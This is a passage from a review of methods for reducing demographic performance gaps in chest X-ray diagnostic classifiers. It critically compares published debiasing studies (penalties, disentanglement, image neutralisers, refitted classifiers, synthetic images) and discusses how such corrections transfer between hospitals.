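Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the mean score is 0 for images without the finding and 1.5 for images with it, which gives an AUC of 0.856. In group B, the means are 0 and 1.2, which gives an AUC of 0.802. If group B's images contain no further signs that a network could learn, training can equalize the AUCs only by making group A's scores noisier. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to group A's scores, then rescaling them, would lower group A's AUC to 0.802. This would close the gap without improving diagnosis for anyone in group B.

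Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that add a fairness penalty to the training error, increasing the penalty step by step. One method used an adversary, and the other two penalised differences between the groups' score distributions or average scores. The label was "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, and the groups were defined by race and ethnicity. As the penalty grew, no measure improved for any group, and any gain in the true positive rate came with more false positives. A large penalty closed the gaps in error rates, but the AUC fell substantially in every group, including the worst-served.

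With standard training, the AUC for "no finding" did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. The largest gaps were between age groups, and label errors may explain part of them. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports that the labelling program had marked "no finding" and agreed with 64% of the labels. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it was lowest for patients aged 80 and over, who also had the lowest AUC.

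Other comparisons have been more favourable. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps in error rates on images from the same source as the training data, with little loss of overall AUC. The two results are compatible because a mild penalty can narrow a gap in error rates by shifting scores without changing how well the classifier ranks images.

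### Separating disease from demographics

Disentanglement trains two embeddings at once, one for disease and one for demographic features, and penalises any overlap between them. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, used a single DenseNet with two branches. One branch produces 128 numbers that predict the finding, and the other produces 128 numbers that predict age, sex and ethnicity. The training error includes three further terms:

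- **Decorrelation of the numbers.** Among patients with the same diagnosis, the numbers in the disease embedding must not vary together with those in the demographic embedding. Like the alternative to LEACE that He and colleagues proposed, this leaves out the differences that arise only from prevalence.
- **Decorrelation of the distances.** Two patients whose demographic embeddings lie close together must not, for that reason, have similar disease embeddings.
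- **Alignment across groups.** Training pulls together the disease embeddings of patients who have the same diagnosis but belong to different groups. Pairs count more if the disease looks similar in both images, so that a mild effusion need not resemble a severe one.

After training, the hospital keeps only the disease branch, so it doesn't need to know a patient's race, sex or age.

They compared their method with six others on 34,809 CheXpert test images. The eight groups combine sex, age (under 60, or 60 and over) and ethnicity (White or non-White). The figures are averages over effusion, cardiomegaly, pneumothorax and "no finding", in AUC points:

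| Training method | Overall AUC | AUC gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.80 | 5.95 | |
| Resampling | 83.09 | 5.78 | −0.17 |
| GroupDRO | 82.07 | 5.42 | −0.53 |
| Adversarial training (DANN) | 81.83 | 5.56 | −0.39 |
| Separate normalisation per group (FairAdaBN) | 82.02 | 5.95 | 0.00 |
| FairREAD | 82.08 | 6.46 | +0.51 |
| New disentanglement method | 83.36 | 5.01 | −0.94 |

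All six debiasing methods lowered the overall AUC. The paper does not report the AUC of the lowest group, so whether that group lost or gained can only be roughly inferred from the table. GroupDRO narrowed the gap by only 0.53 points but lowered the overall AUC by 1.73. If the lowest group had lost nothing, the highest AUC could have fallen by at most 0.53. The lowest group therefore lost too, unless the groups in between or the comparisons across groups lost far more than the groups at either end. The same reasoning applies to adversarial training. The new method lowered the overall AUC by 0.44 and narrowed the gap by 0.94, so the lowest group may or may not have gained.

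Much of each gap may be due to chance. Even if the classifier performed equally well on eight groups of equal size, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an average gap of about 3 points for these four findings. Unequal group sizes and repeated images of the same patients would raise that figure. Sun and colleagues report neither confidence intervals for the gaps nor results from repeated training, so a narrowing of 0.94 points may not exceed the variation between training runs.

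The new method also removed little demographic information. A small neural network could still predict sex from the disease embedding with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after standard training. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 69.4% for age and from 62.0% to 59.4% for ethnicity. Adversarial training, which is meant to hide these features, left the accuracy for sex at 86.0%.

#### Separate figures for effusion and cardiomegaly

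*FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) reports the gaps for each finding. The method first trains an image network whose embedding overlaps as little as possible with an embedding of the patient's demographics. It then feeds the patient's age, sex and race back in through a separate path, on the grounds that they can be medically relevant, while an adversary keeps the image embedding free of demographic information. A hospital using the method needs to know each patient's group, partly because each group has its own decision threshold.

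They tested six methods on CheXpert with the same kind of eight groups. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs:

| Training method | Cardiomegaly AUC | Cardiomegaly gap | Effusion AUC | Effusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.853 | 0.075 ± 0.007 | 0.888 | 0.047 ± 0.004 |
| Orthogonal embeddings (FCRO) | 0.842 | 0.082 ± 0.022 | 0.880 | 0.040 ± 0.002 |
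| Adversary on the embedding (LNTL) | 0.836 | 0.104 ± 0.011 | 0.866 | 0.046 ± 0.005 |
| Separate normalisation per group (FairAdaBN) | 0.877 | 0.075 ± 0.010 | 0.896 | 0.048 ± 0.009 |
| Adversary on the score | 0.873 | 0.073 ± 0.002 | 0.889 | 0.041 ± 0.002 |
| FairREAD | 0.880 | 0.073 ± 0.007 | 0.901 | 0.038 ± 0.003 |

For cardiomegaly, no method narrowed the gap by more than 0.002, well within the variation between runs. The adversary on the embedding widened the gap by 0.029 and lowered the overall AUC by 0.017. The lowest group's AUC probably fell, because otherwise the highest group's would have had to rise by at least 0.029 while the overall AUC fell.

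For effusion, three methods narrowed the gap by 0.006 to 0.009, which is more than the standard deviations between runs. But all five runs used the same test images, so these standard deviations, like those of Weber and colleagues, don't include the variation between patients.

The rise in overall AUC also needs caution, because Gao and colleagues removed images from CheXpert so that the prevalence of both findings differed by about 16 percentage points between groups. A classifier that uses the patient's group can then rank patients better across groups without ranking them better within any group. FairREAD and FairAdaBN both use the group. The adversary on the score does not, yet it raised the AUC for cardiomegaly by 0.020, so use of the group cannot explain the whole rise.

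The altered data may also be why the two comparisons disagree about FairREAD. Gao and colleagues, who developed it, found that it narrowed the average gap over four findings from 0.096 to 0.076, while Sun and colleagues found that it widened the gap. The two groups also tested different findings, with Gao and colleagues using fracture and pneumonia in place of pneumothorax and "no finding". The average gap over Gao and colleagues' four findings had a standard deviation between runs of 0.006 to 0.009. The best result of Sun and colleagues, a narrowing of 0.0094, is about the same size as that variation.

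Thresholds affected the error rates more than training did. Gao and colleagues left the network unchanged and replaced the default threshold of 0.5 with thresholds fitted to balance the error rates within each group, which reduced the average gap in error rates from 0.377 to 0.129. They used the fitted thresholds for all six methods in their comparison.

#### Disentanglement within parts of the image

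*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) divides each radiograph into patches and keeps those whose embeddings best match a text embedding of the label. A gradient-reversal adversary then removes information about race or sex from the selected patches. The paper tests only the "no finding" label and does not report AUC. It instead reports the lowest group's result divided by the highest group's, for both accuracy and the true positive rate, so 1 means equality.

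Stride-Net had mixed results. Compared with an ordinary network of the same type, it raised the true positive ratio between race groups in MIMIC-CXR from 0.767 to 0.870 and average accuracy from 0.772 to 0.805, but the accuracy ratio between race groups fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.922. For groups that combine race and gender, its accuracy ratio in MIMIC-CXR was 0.879, compared with 0.918 for a ResNet-18 with standard training. In CheXpert, the true positive ratio for these combined groups was only 0.466, so the classifier recognised clear radiographs less than half as often in one group as in another.

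Accuracy is a weak measure for the label "no finding". In the CheXpert images that Zhang and colleagues used, 10% have this label, so a classifier that never assigned it would be right 90% of the time. Stride-Net's accuracy in CheXpert was 0.903 to 0.909 in the main comparison. The Stride-Net paper also presents two comparison methods as debiasing techniques, but the works it cites for them are the audits by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which trained ordinary classifiers.

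### Editing the images

Some researchers change the radiographs so that race, sex or age is harder to recognise. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, distorted MIMIC-CXR images at random by rotating them up to 90 degrees, slanting them, shrinking them to as little as 40% of their size and applying a fisheye effect. This needs no information about the patients. A hospital can also use it on new images without retraining, by averaging the classifier's scores on 12 distorted copies of each image.

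The distortions made race harder to predict. The AUC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, but the AUC for sex only from 0.992 to 0.986. The effect on the average AUC gap over ten findings, which include effusion and cardiomegaly, was small:

| Groups | No distortion | Distorted training images | Distorted test images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Age | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
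| Sex | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

Training on distorted images narrowed the AUC gap for race and widened it for age and sex. All of these changes are far smaller than the published uncertainty, with an interval for the original race gap of −0.020 to 0.099. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues instead emphasise gaps in the error rate, which shrank by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. They also tested balanced sampling, separate models for each group, adversarial training and three penalty methods, and found that none was consistently best.

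A more targeted approach is to train a network that redraws the radiograph with the signs of sex or age neutralised. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, did this with the NIH images. Their neutraliser has an adjustable strength, where 0 leaves the image unchanged, 0.5 should make the signs of sex neutral, and 1 should make a woman's radiograph look like a man's. They built one version around a convolutional network, following an earlier design, and another around a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to each other.

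At a strength of 0.5, the transformer version lowered the AUC for recognising sex from 0.997 to 0.83 and for age group from 0.94 to 0.80. At a strength of 1, the AUC for sex was 0.016. Reversing the classifier's predictions would raise that to 0.984, so the edited images still reveal the patient's sex, although the paper treats the result as near-complete removal.

They then trained disease classifiers on the edited images and compared them with other strategies. The table gives medians over 15 labels, with two age groups and two sexes:

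| Strategy | Age: lowest AUC | Age: gap | Sex: lowest AUC | Sex: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.731 | 0.052 | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.737 | 0.049 | 0.749 | 0.030 |
| Transformer neutraliser | 0.698 | 0.053 | 0.746 | 0.026 |
| Blending images across groups | 0.609 | 0.026 | 0.628 | 0.036 |
| Blending embeddings across groups | 0.638 | 0.043 | 0.711 | 0.031 |
| Convolutional neutraliser | 0.490 | 0.019 | 0.486 | 0.022 |

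The convolutional neutraliser has the smallest gap for both age and sex, so ranking the strategies by gap alone would put it first. But its gaps are small because it performs no better than chance, and it has the lowest AUC for the worst-performing subgroup. The spread of subgroup AUCs did not differ significantly across the six strategies (p = 0.32), while the AUC of the worst-performing subgroup did, by a wide margin.

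This extreme result probably reflects a training failure rather than harm from hiding sex, because the images from the convolutional neutraliser still revealed sex with an AUC of 0.996. The paper that introduced the original design had reported a lowest AUC of 0.765 for age and 0.776 for sex, with gaps of 0.022 and 0.006, but Solomon and colleagues could not reproduce this. The strategies also received different amounts of training, which makes the comparison less reliable. With the transformer version, the lowest AUC fell by 0.033 for age and 0.014 for sex, and the sex gap narrowed by 0.005. The study does not cover race and gives no subgroup figures for effusion or cardiomegaly.

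### Refitting the final classifier

The approach that takes the least computation freezes a trained network and replaces only its last layer. Like orthogonalization, it leaves the network that produces the embeddings unchanged, but it changes how the classifier uses the embeddings instead of removing anything from them. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) compressed the 1,024-number embeddings of a DenseNet-121 with principal component analysis and trained XGBoost on the result. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. This requires fitting about 20,000 parameters, compared with about 8 million for retraining the whole network.

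The researchers tested effusion, cardiomegaly, edema and lung opacity in CheXpert. Their charts show higher overall performance and smaller gaps by sex, age and race than the original network had. A new logistic regression layer narrowed the gaps for sex and age but did less for race. XGBoost did as well as or better than full retraining with balanced sampling, adversarial training or extra images of the worse-served groups. The gaps narrowed most when the researchers also chose the training images by active learning. They began with 15,000 images and, in each of ten rounds, added the 2,000 that the classifier was least certain about.

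However, these are gaps in the area under the precision-recall curve, which can differ between groups just because prevalence differs. The original network had an average gap of 8.7 points by race, 4.1 by age and 1.6 by sex. The researchers also chose the XGBoost settings using a score that subtracts the three gaps from overall performance, which favours small gaps in this measure whatever their cause.

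For effusion in women they give the false negative rate, the share of effusions that the classifier missed:

| | White women | Asian women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The largest difference between the groups in the rate of missed effusions fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. Most of this came from better detection in White women, who had the highest rate, and a small part came from slightly worse detection in Asian women, who had the lowest. Mottez and colleagues write that the method lowered the rates in the subgroups, but the rate rose slightly in Asian women. They give no confidence intervals for these rates. They also describe choosing thresholds that would detect more than 95% of effusions, whereas the published rates imply about 85%.

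### When a wider gap may be acceptable

Narrowing the gap between groups can leave everyone worse off, so a classifier with a wider gap might be better for every group. Under the principle of positive-sum fairness, a wider gap is acceptable if no group loses. This would allow developers to use race, sex or age as inputs when doing so improves diagnosis, even if some groups benefit more than others.

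Suppose a hospital's classifier has an AUC of 0.86 for White patients and 0.81 for Black patients, and the hospital can replace it with one of three others:

| Classifier | White patients | Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| P | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| R | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

A hospital that looked only at the gap would choose Q, which is worse for both groups. Positive-sum fairness accepts P but rules out Q. It also rules out R, because the AUC for White patients would fall by 0.02. Under minimax fairness, R is the best choice because it has the highest AUC for the worse-served group.

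Zhang and colleagues come close to the positive-sum view. They recommend a Pareto optimal model, meaning one in which no group can do better without another doing worse. They also argue that not every gap needs correcting, since a diagnosis may be inherently harder in some patients, such as older people with several diseases. Their condition rules out levelling down, but both P and R could meet it, so it doesn't determine how much one group should give up for another.

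The main dispute is over the choice between P and R. Positive-sum fairness takes the current classifier as its baseline and rules out any change that makes it perform worse for any group, including the best-served one. If the classifier serves Black patients badly because developers collected too few of their images, the rule would block any correction that made it even slightly worse for White patients. Someone who thinks the baseline is itself unjust has no reason to accept the rule.

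A group can also be worse off without any fall in its own AUC. If a new classifier raised only the scores of White patients with an effusion, Black patients with an effusion would wait longer in a queue sorted by urgency. A hospital that applied the positive-sum rule to such a queue would have to check the cross-group comparisons too.

It is also hard to show that no group has lost, since a nonsignificant loss may still be real. In the pneumonia study, women's AUC rose by 0.014 and men's fell by 0.004, so a strict reading of the rule would reject the debiased classifier over a loss well within chance. Nobody can apply the rule to the effusion and cardiomegaly results of Sun and colleagues or Gao and colleagues, because they published the gaps without each group's AUC.

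## Debiased classifiers tested at other hospitals

Most of the debiasing studies above tested their classifiers on images from the same hospital as the training images. A hospital that buys a classifier will usually get one trained elsewhere, so it needs to know whether a gap that the developer narrowed will stay narrow for its own patients. It may not, since in the audits the race group with the lowest effusion AUC differed between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

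### How a correction can fail elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the published version of the 2023 preprint mentioned above, compared six public collections of radiographs:

| Collection | Images | Aged 60 or over | Effusion | Cardiomegaly | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 357,167 | 55% | 20.0% | 14.9% | Yes |
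| CheXpert, Stanford | 222,792 | 55% | 38.6% | 12.1% | Yes |
| NIH, Bethesda | 112,120 | 24% | 11.9% | 2.5% | No |
| SIIM, Bethesda | 11,582 | 25% | No label | No label | No |
| PadChest, Alicante | 144,478 | 61% | 5.9% | 9.5% | No |
| VinDr-CXR, Hanoi | 6,354 | 35% | 7.5% | 22.6% | No |

These differences come partly from the patients and partly from the labels. For example, radiologists labeled the VinDr images directly, while a program extracted the CheXpert labels from radiology reports.

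Debiasing fits a correction to the way that group, disease, equipment and labels go together at one hospital. If they go together differently at another, the correction can fail or overcorrect. Suppose that portable machines, which magnify the heart, raise a classifier's cardiomegaly score by 1, whether or not the heart is enlarged. At hospital 1, 20% of group A's images and 60% of group B's are portable, so B's scores are on average 0.4 higher than those of A patients with the same diagnosis. The developer subtracts 0.4 from every score in B and sells the classifier to two other hospitals:

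| | Portable images, A | Portable images, B | B's score minus A's, uncorrected | B's score minus A's, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 20% | 60% | +0.4 | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 40% | 40% | 0 | −0.4 |
| Hospital 3 | 60% | 20% | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The correction creates a difference at hospital 2 and doubles an existing one at hospital 3. Subgroup AUCs would not show either problem. Separate thresholds for each group, such as those Gao and colleagues fitted on CheXpert training images, can fail in the same way. Correcting for the X-ray view instead of the group would work at all three hospitals if portable machines affect the scores equally everywhere.

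A change in disease prevalence can also undo a correction, depending on what the debiasing method equalises. Adversarial training can align the groups' embeddings either overall or within each diagnosis. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that only alignment within each diagnosis holds when the groups' prevalence changes.

A group's overall score distribution combines the scores of its patients with and without the finding, so it depends on how common the finding is. Suppose that in both groups, scores average 1.5 with the finding and 0 without it. If 30% of each group has the finding, both groups average 0.45. At a hospital where the prevalence is 20% in one group and 40% in the other, the averages are 0.3 and 0.6, but the scores of patients with the same diagnosis are still as comparable between the groups as before.

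Parikh and colleagues confirmed this on tabular data by training with equal prevalence and testing with increasingly unequal prevalence. With overall alignment, the gap between the groups in the share classified as positive grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With alignment within each diagnosis, the gap in error rates stayed small, at 0.05 and then 0.03.

The radiograph experiment used only CheXpert, with half of the women's positive images removed. For cardiomegaly, the gap in error rates between the sexes was 0.09 with standard training, 0.05 with overall alignment and 0.01 with alignment within each diagnosis. Both methods lowered the overall AUC only from 0.85 to 0.84, but they also increased the difference in risk between women and men with the same score. The proof assumes that patients of the same group and diagnosis produce the same kinds of images at both hospitals, which different machines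 or labelling rules would violate.

### Fairness in Boston and elsewhere

To test whether debiasing carries over to other hospitals, Yang and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect effusion, cardiomegaly, pneumothorax or "no finding". They used standard training, balanced sampling, GroupDRO, adversarial training across all patients (DANN), adversarial training among patients with the same diagnosis (CDANN), and a general technique that averages the network's weights over the course of training. With four attributes, and 12 settings and three random starting points for each method, this gave 3,456 networks.

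They measured the fairness gap with error rates, not AUC. For the three diseases, the gap is the difference between two groups in the share of cases missed. For "no finding", it is the difference in the share of abnormal images labeled clear. They compared Black with White patients, women with men, patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, and Black women with White men. They report the overall AUC and the AUC of the group with the lowest AUC, but not the AUC gap between groups.

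They found larger gaps in networks that encoded an attribute more strongly, with correlations of 0.81 for cardiomegaly by age, 0.71 for effusion by race and 0.59 for pneumothorax by sex. Gupta and colleagues found no consistent link between encoding and AUC differences, but the results are compatible because a shift in scores can leave AUC differences unchanged. The correlations do not show that encoding causes the gaps, though Askari and Golnari's erasure experiment on CheXpert gives some support for a causal link for age.

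On new images from Boston, the standard networks' rates of missed cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. GroupDRO and DANN produced networks that closed this gap with a similar overall AUC. Yang and colleagues found that the AUC of the group with the lowest AUC was also similar, so the narrower gap did not depend on ranking that group's images worse.

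For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates also had larger differences between groups in how well scores matched actual risk. They had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a measure similar to the area under the precision-recall curve. The pattern was similar for effusion.

Yang and colleagues then merged the other five collections into one test set. Networks with a higher overall AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher one on the merged set, but networks with small fairness gaps in Boston did not reliably have small gaps elsewhere. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute and below 0.5 for three more. It was 0.98 for effusion by age but −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race combined, where the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For cardiomegaly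 by race, networks with the best available trade-off between AUC and fairness in Boston often did not have the best trade-off elsewhere.

Two features of the design limit these results. A merged test set can mix differences between hospitals with differences between groups, except in the race comparisons, which use only CheXpert. Yang and colleagues also chose the decision threshold separately for each dataset. A hospital that kept the developer's threshold because it had no labelled images of its own might see different gaps.

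They traced the change in a gap to its sources with a simple identity:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One network trained on CheXpert to recognise clear radiographs mislabelled abnormal images as clear about equally often for women and men at Stanford, with a difference of −0.1 percentage points (women minus men). On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Adding the difference between these increases to the Stanford gap gives a new gap of 3.0 points, close to the reported 3.2. The gap in Boston therefore arose because the error rate increased more for women.

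### Choosing a model for an unseen hospital

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the buyer's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training hospital. They considered only networks whose overall AUC was close to that of the best standard network. For each combination of outside dataset, label and attribute, they compared the chosen network's gap with the smallest gap any of the networks achieved.

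Networks whose embeddings revealed the least about the patient's group had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than networks chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Among the networks with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, DANN's had the smallest gaps at the new hospitals. One possible explanation is that a small gap in Boston may result from errors that happen to cancel out there, while a network that encodes little about race or age has less opportunity to rely on links that hold only in Boston.

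The evidence for this rule is weaker than its p-values suggest. The comparison with the smallest-gap rule has a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, but the averages cover only 42 combinations. A rank test on two sets of 42 values cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the test seems to have treated 1,000 bootstrap averages as separate observations. More bootstrap draws would lower such a p-value without adding evidence. The 42 combinations are not independent either, because they share networks and patients. Only eight of them involve race, all in CheXpert, so the rule's advantage for race was measured at only one outside hospital.

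DANN's success is also surprising given the proof by Parikh and colleagues, because DANN aims for overall alignment, which fails when prevalence changes. Parikh and colleagues explain such results by arguing that common methods remove only some demographic information, and that this partial removal acts as a mild, useful constraint on training. They advise reducing demographic encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate prediction, and aligning within each diagnosis. This is close to the selection rule of Yang and colleagues, which also sets a minimum for AUC. The disagreement is over whether removing all the demographic information would be better still, and these experiments cannot settle it because none of the methods removed all of it.

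Hospitals still take a risk when they buy a model chosen by a good selection rule. Yang and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data, and they recommend that hospitals monitor a model's results for each group after installing it.

### Training on synthetic images

Adding training images is another way to prepare a classifier for new hospitals. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on 201,055 CheXpert radiographs, using each image's diagnosis but not the patient's sex or race. They trained classifiers for effusion, cardiomegaly, edema, atelectasis and consolidation on real images, synthetic images or a mixture. The classifier trained only on synthetic images had the best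 balance of accuracy and fairness.

On 17,723 images from the NIH collection, the debiased classifier's average AUC over the five findings was 5.2% higher than that of a baseline trained on real images. The AUC gap between men and women fell by 44.6%, or 0.031, which implies a drop from about 0.070 to 0.039. AUC rose most for cardiomegaly, by 21.1%, and the gain for effusion was larger on the NIH images than on CheXpert.

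Ktena and colleagues give no AUC for each sex in the text, but levelling down is unlikely. A rise of 5.2% is more than 0.03 for any starting AUC above 0.6. If the same sex had the higher AUC before and after, an average gain of that size and a gap narrower by 0.031 imply that the sex with the lower AUC gained about 0.047 and the other about 0.016.

The paper also reports a 31.7% smaller AUC gap between race groups on CheXpert, but this result is much less reliable. The test data has 15 race categories, including American Indian or Alaska Native (30 patients) and declined to answer (31 patients). A gap between the best and worst of so many small groups would be mostly due to chance. The NIH collection has no race labels, so the study could not test whether the race gap stays narrow at a new hospital.

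Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, took a similar approach at more sites. Their generator learned from MIMIC-CXR and takes the patient's sex, age and race as inputs. They used it to make 565,154 images with a more even mix of races, pretrained a classifier on these, and then trained it further on 66,000 real images. The table compares this classifier with one that had no synthetic pretraining. The AUCs are averages over all labels, and the gaps are between the best and worst of eight groups:

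| Test images | Overall AUC | AUC gap, sex and race | AUC gap, sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.110 → 0.104 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.114 → 0.085 |
| NIH | 0.661 → 0.726 | No race labels | 0.210 → 0.168 |
| PadChest | 0.721 → 0.781 | No race labels | 0.295 → 0.315 |

These results partly confirm those of Ktena and colleagues, since synthetic images again raised the AUC at every outside hospital and narrowed most of the gaps. They also fit the finding that fairness at one hospital poorly predicts fairness at another. The gap by sex and race did not change in Boston but narrowed at Stanford, and the gap by sex and age widened in Alicante. The confidence intervals before and after overlap in every case, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

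In Alicante, the AUC rose in all eight groups defined by sex and age, but the gap widened because it rose more in the best-served group than in the worst-served. Under positive-sum fairness, a hospital there should prefer the new classifier because the wider gap harmed no group.

It is unclear how much the even mix of races contributed, because Moroianu and colleagues did not test synthetic images with the original mix. The gains could come from the number of images alone. Ktena and colleagues narrowed the sex gap without controlling the sex of the synthetic patients, which suggests that balancing the groups is not essential.

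### Other recent tests

Some debiasing methods lose part of their benefit after transfer learning, which adapts a model to a new task or dataset. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) compares ways of debiasing models trained to match radiographs with text. FairCLIP, an existing method, improved race fairness by 34% over an ordinary model when used without further training, but by only 14% after transfer learning. The paper's own adversarial method still had a 32% advantage after transfer. These percentages average the gains on five fairness measures, so they do not show how much any group's AUC changed.

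Age gaps seem to persist across hospitals more than other gaps. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an ordinary DenseNet-161 had its lowest F1 scores for patients under 40 in all three datasets for which the paper gives figures. F1 tends to be lower for rarer findings, which may explain part of this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a foundation model underdiagnosed younger patients across five international collections. Neither model was debiased, but both results fit the correlation of 0.98 for effusion by age. An age correction that works at one hospital may therefore be more likely to work at the next than a race correction, which these studies could test at only two hospitals.
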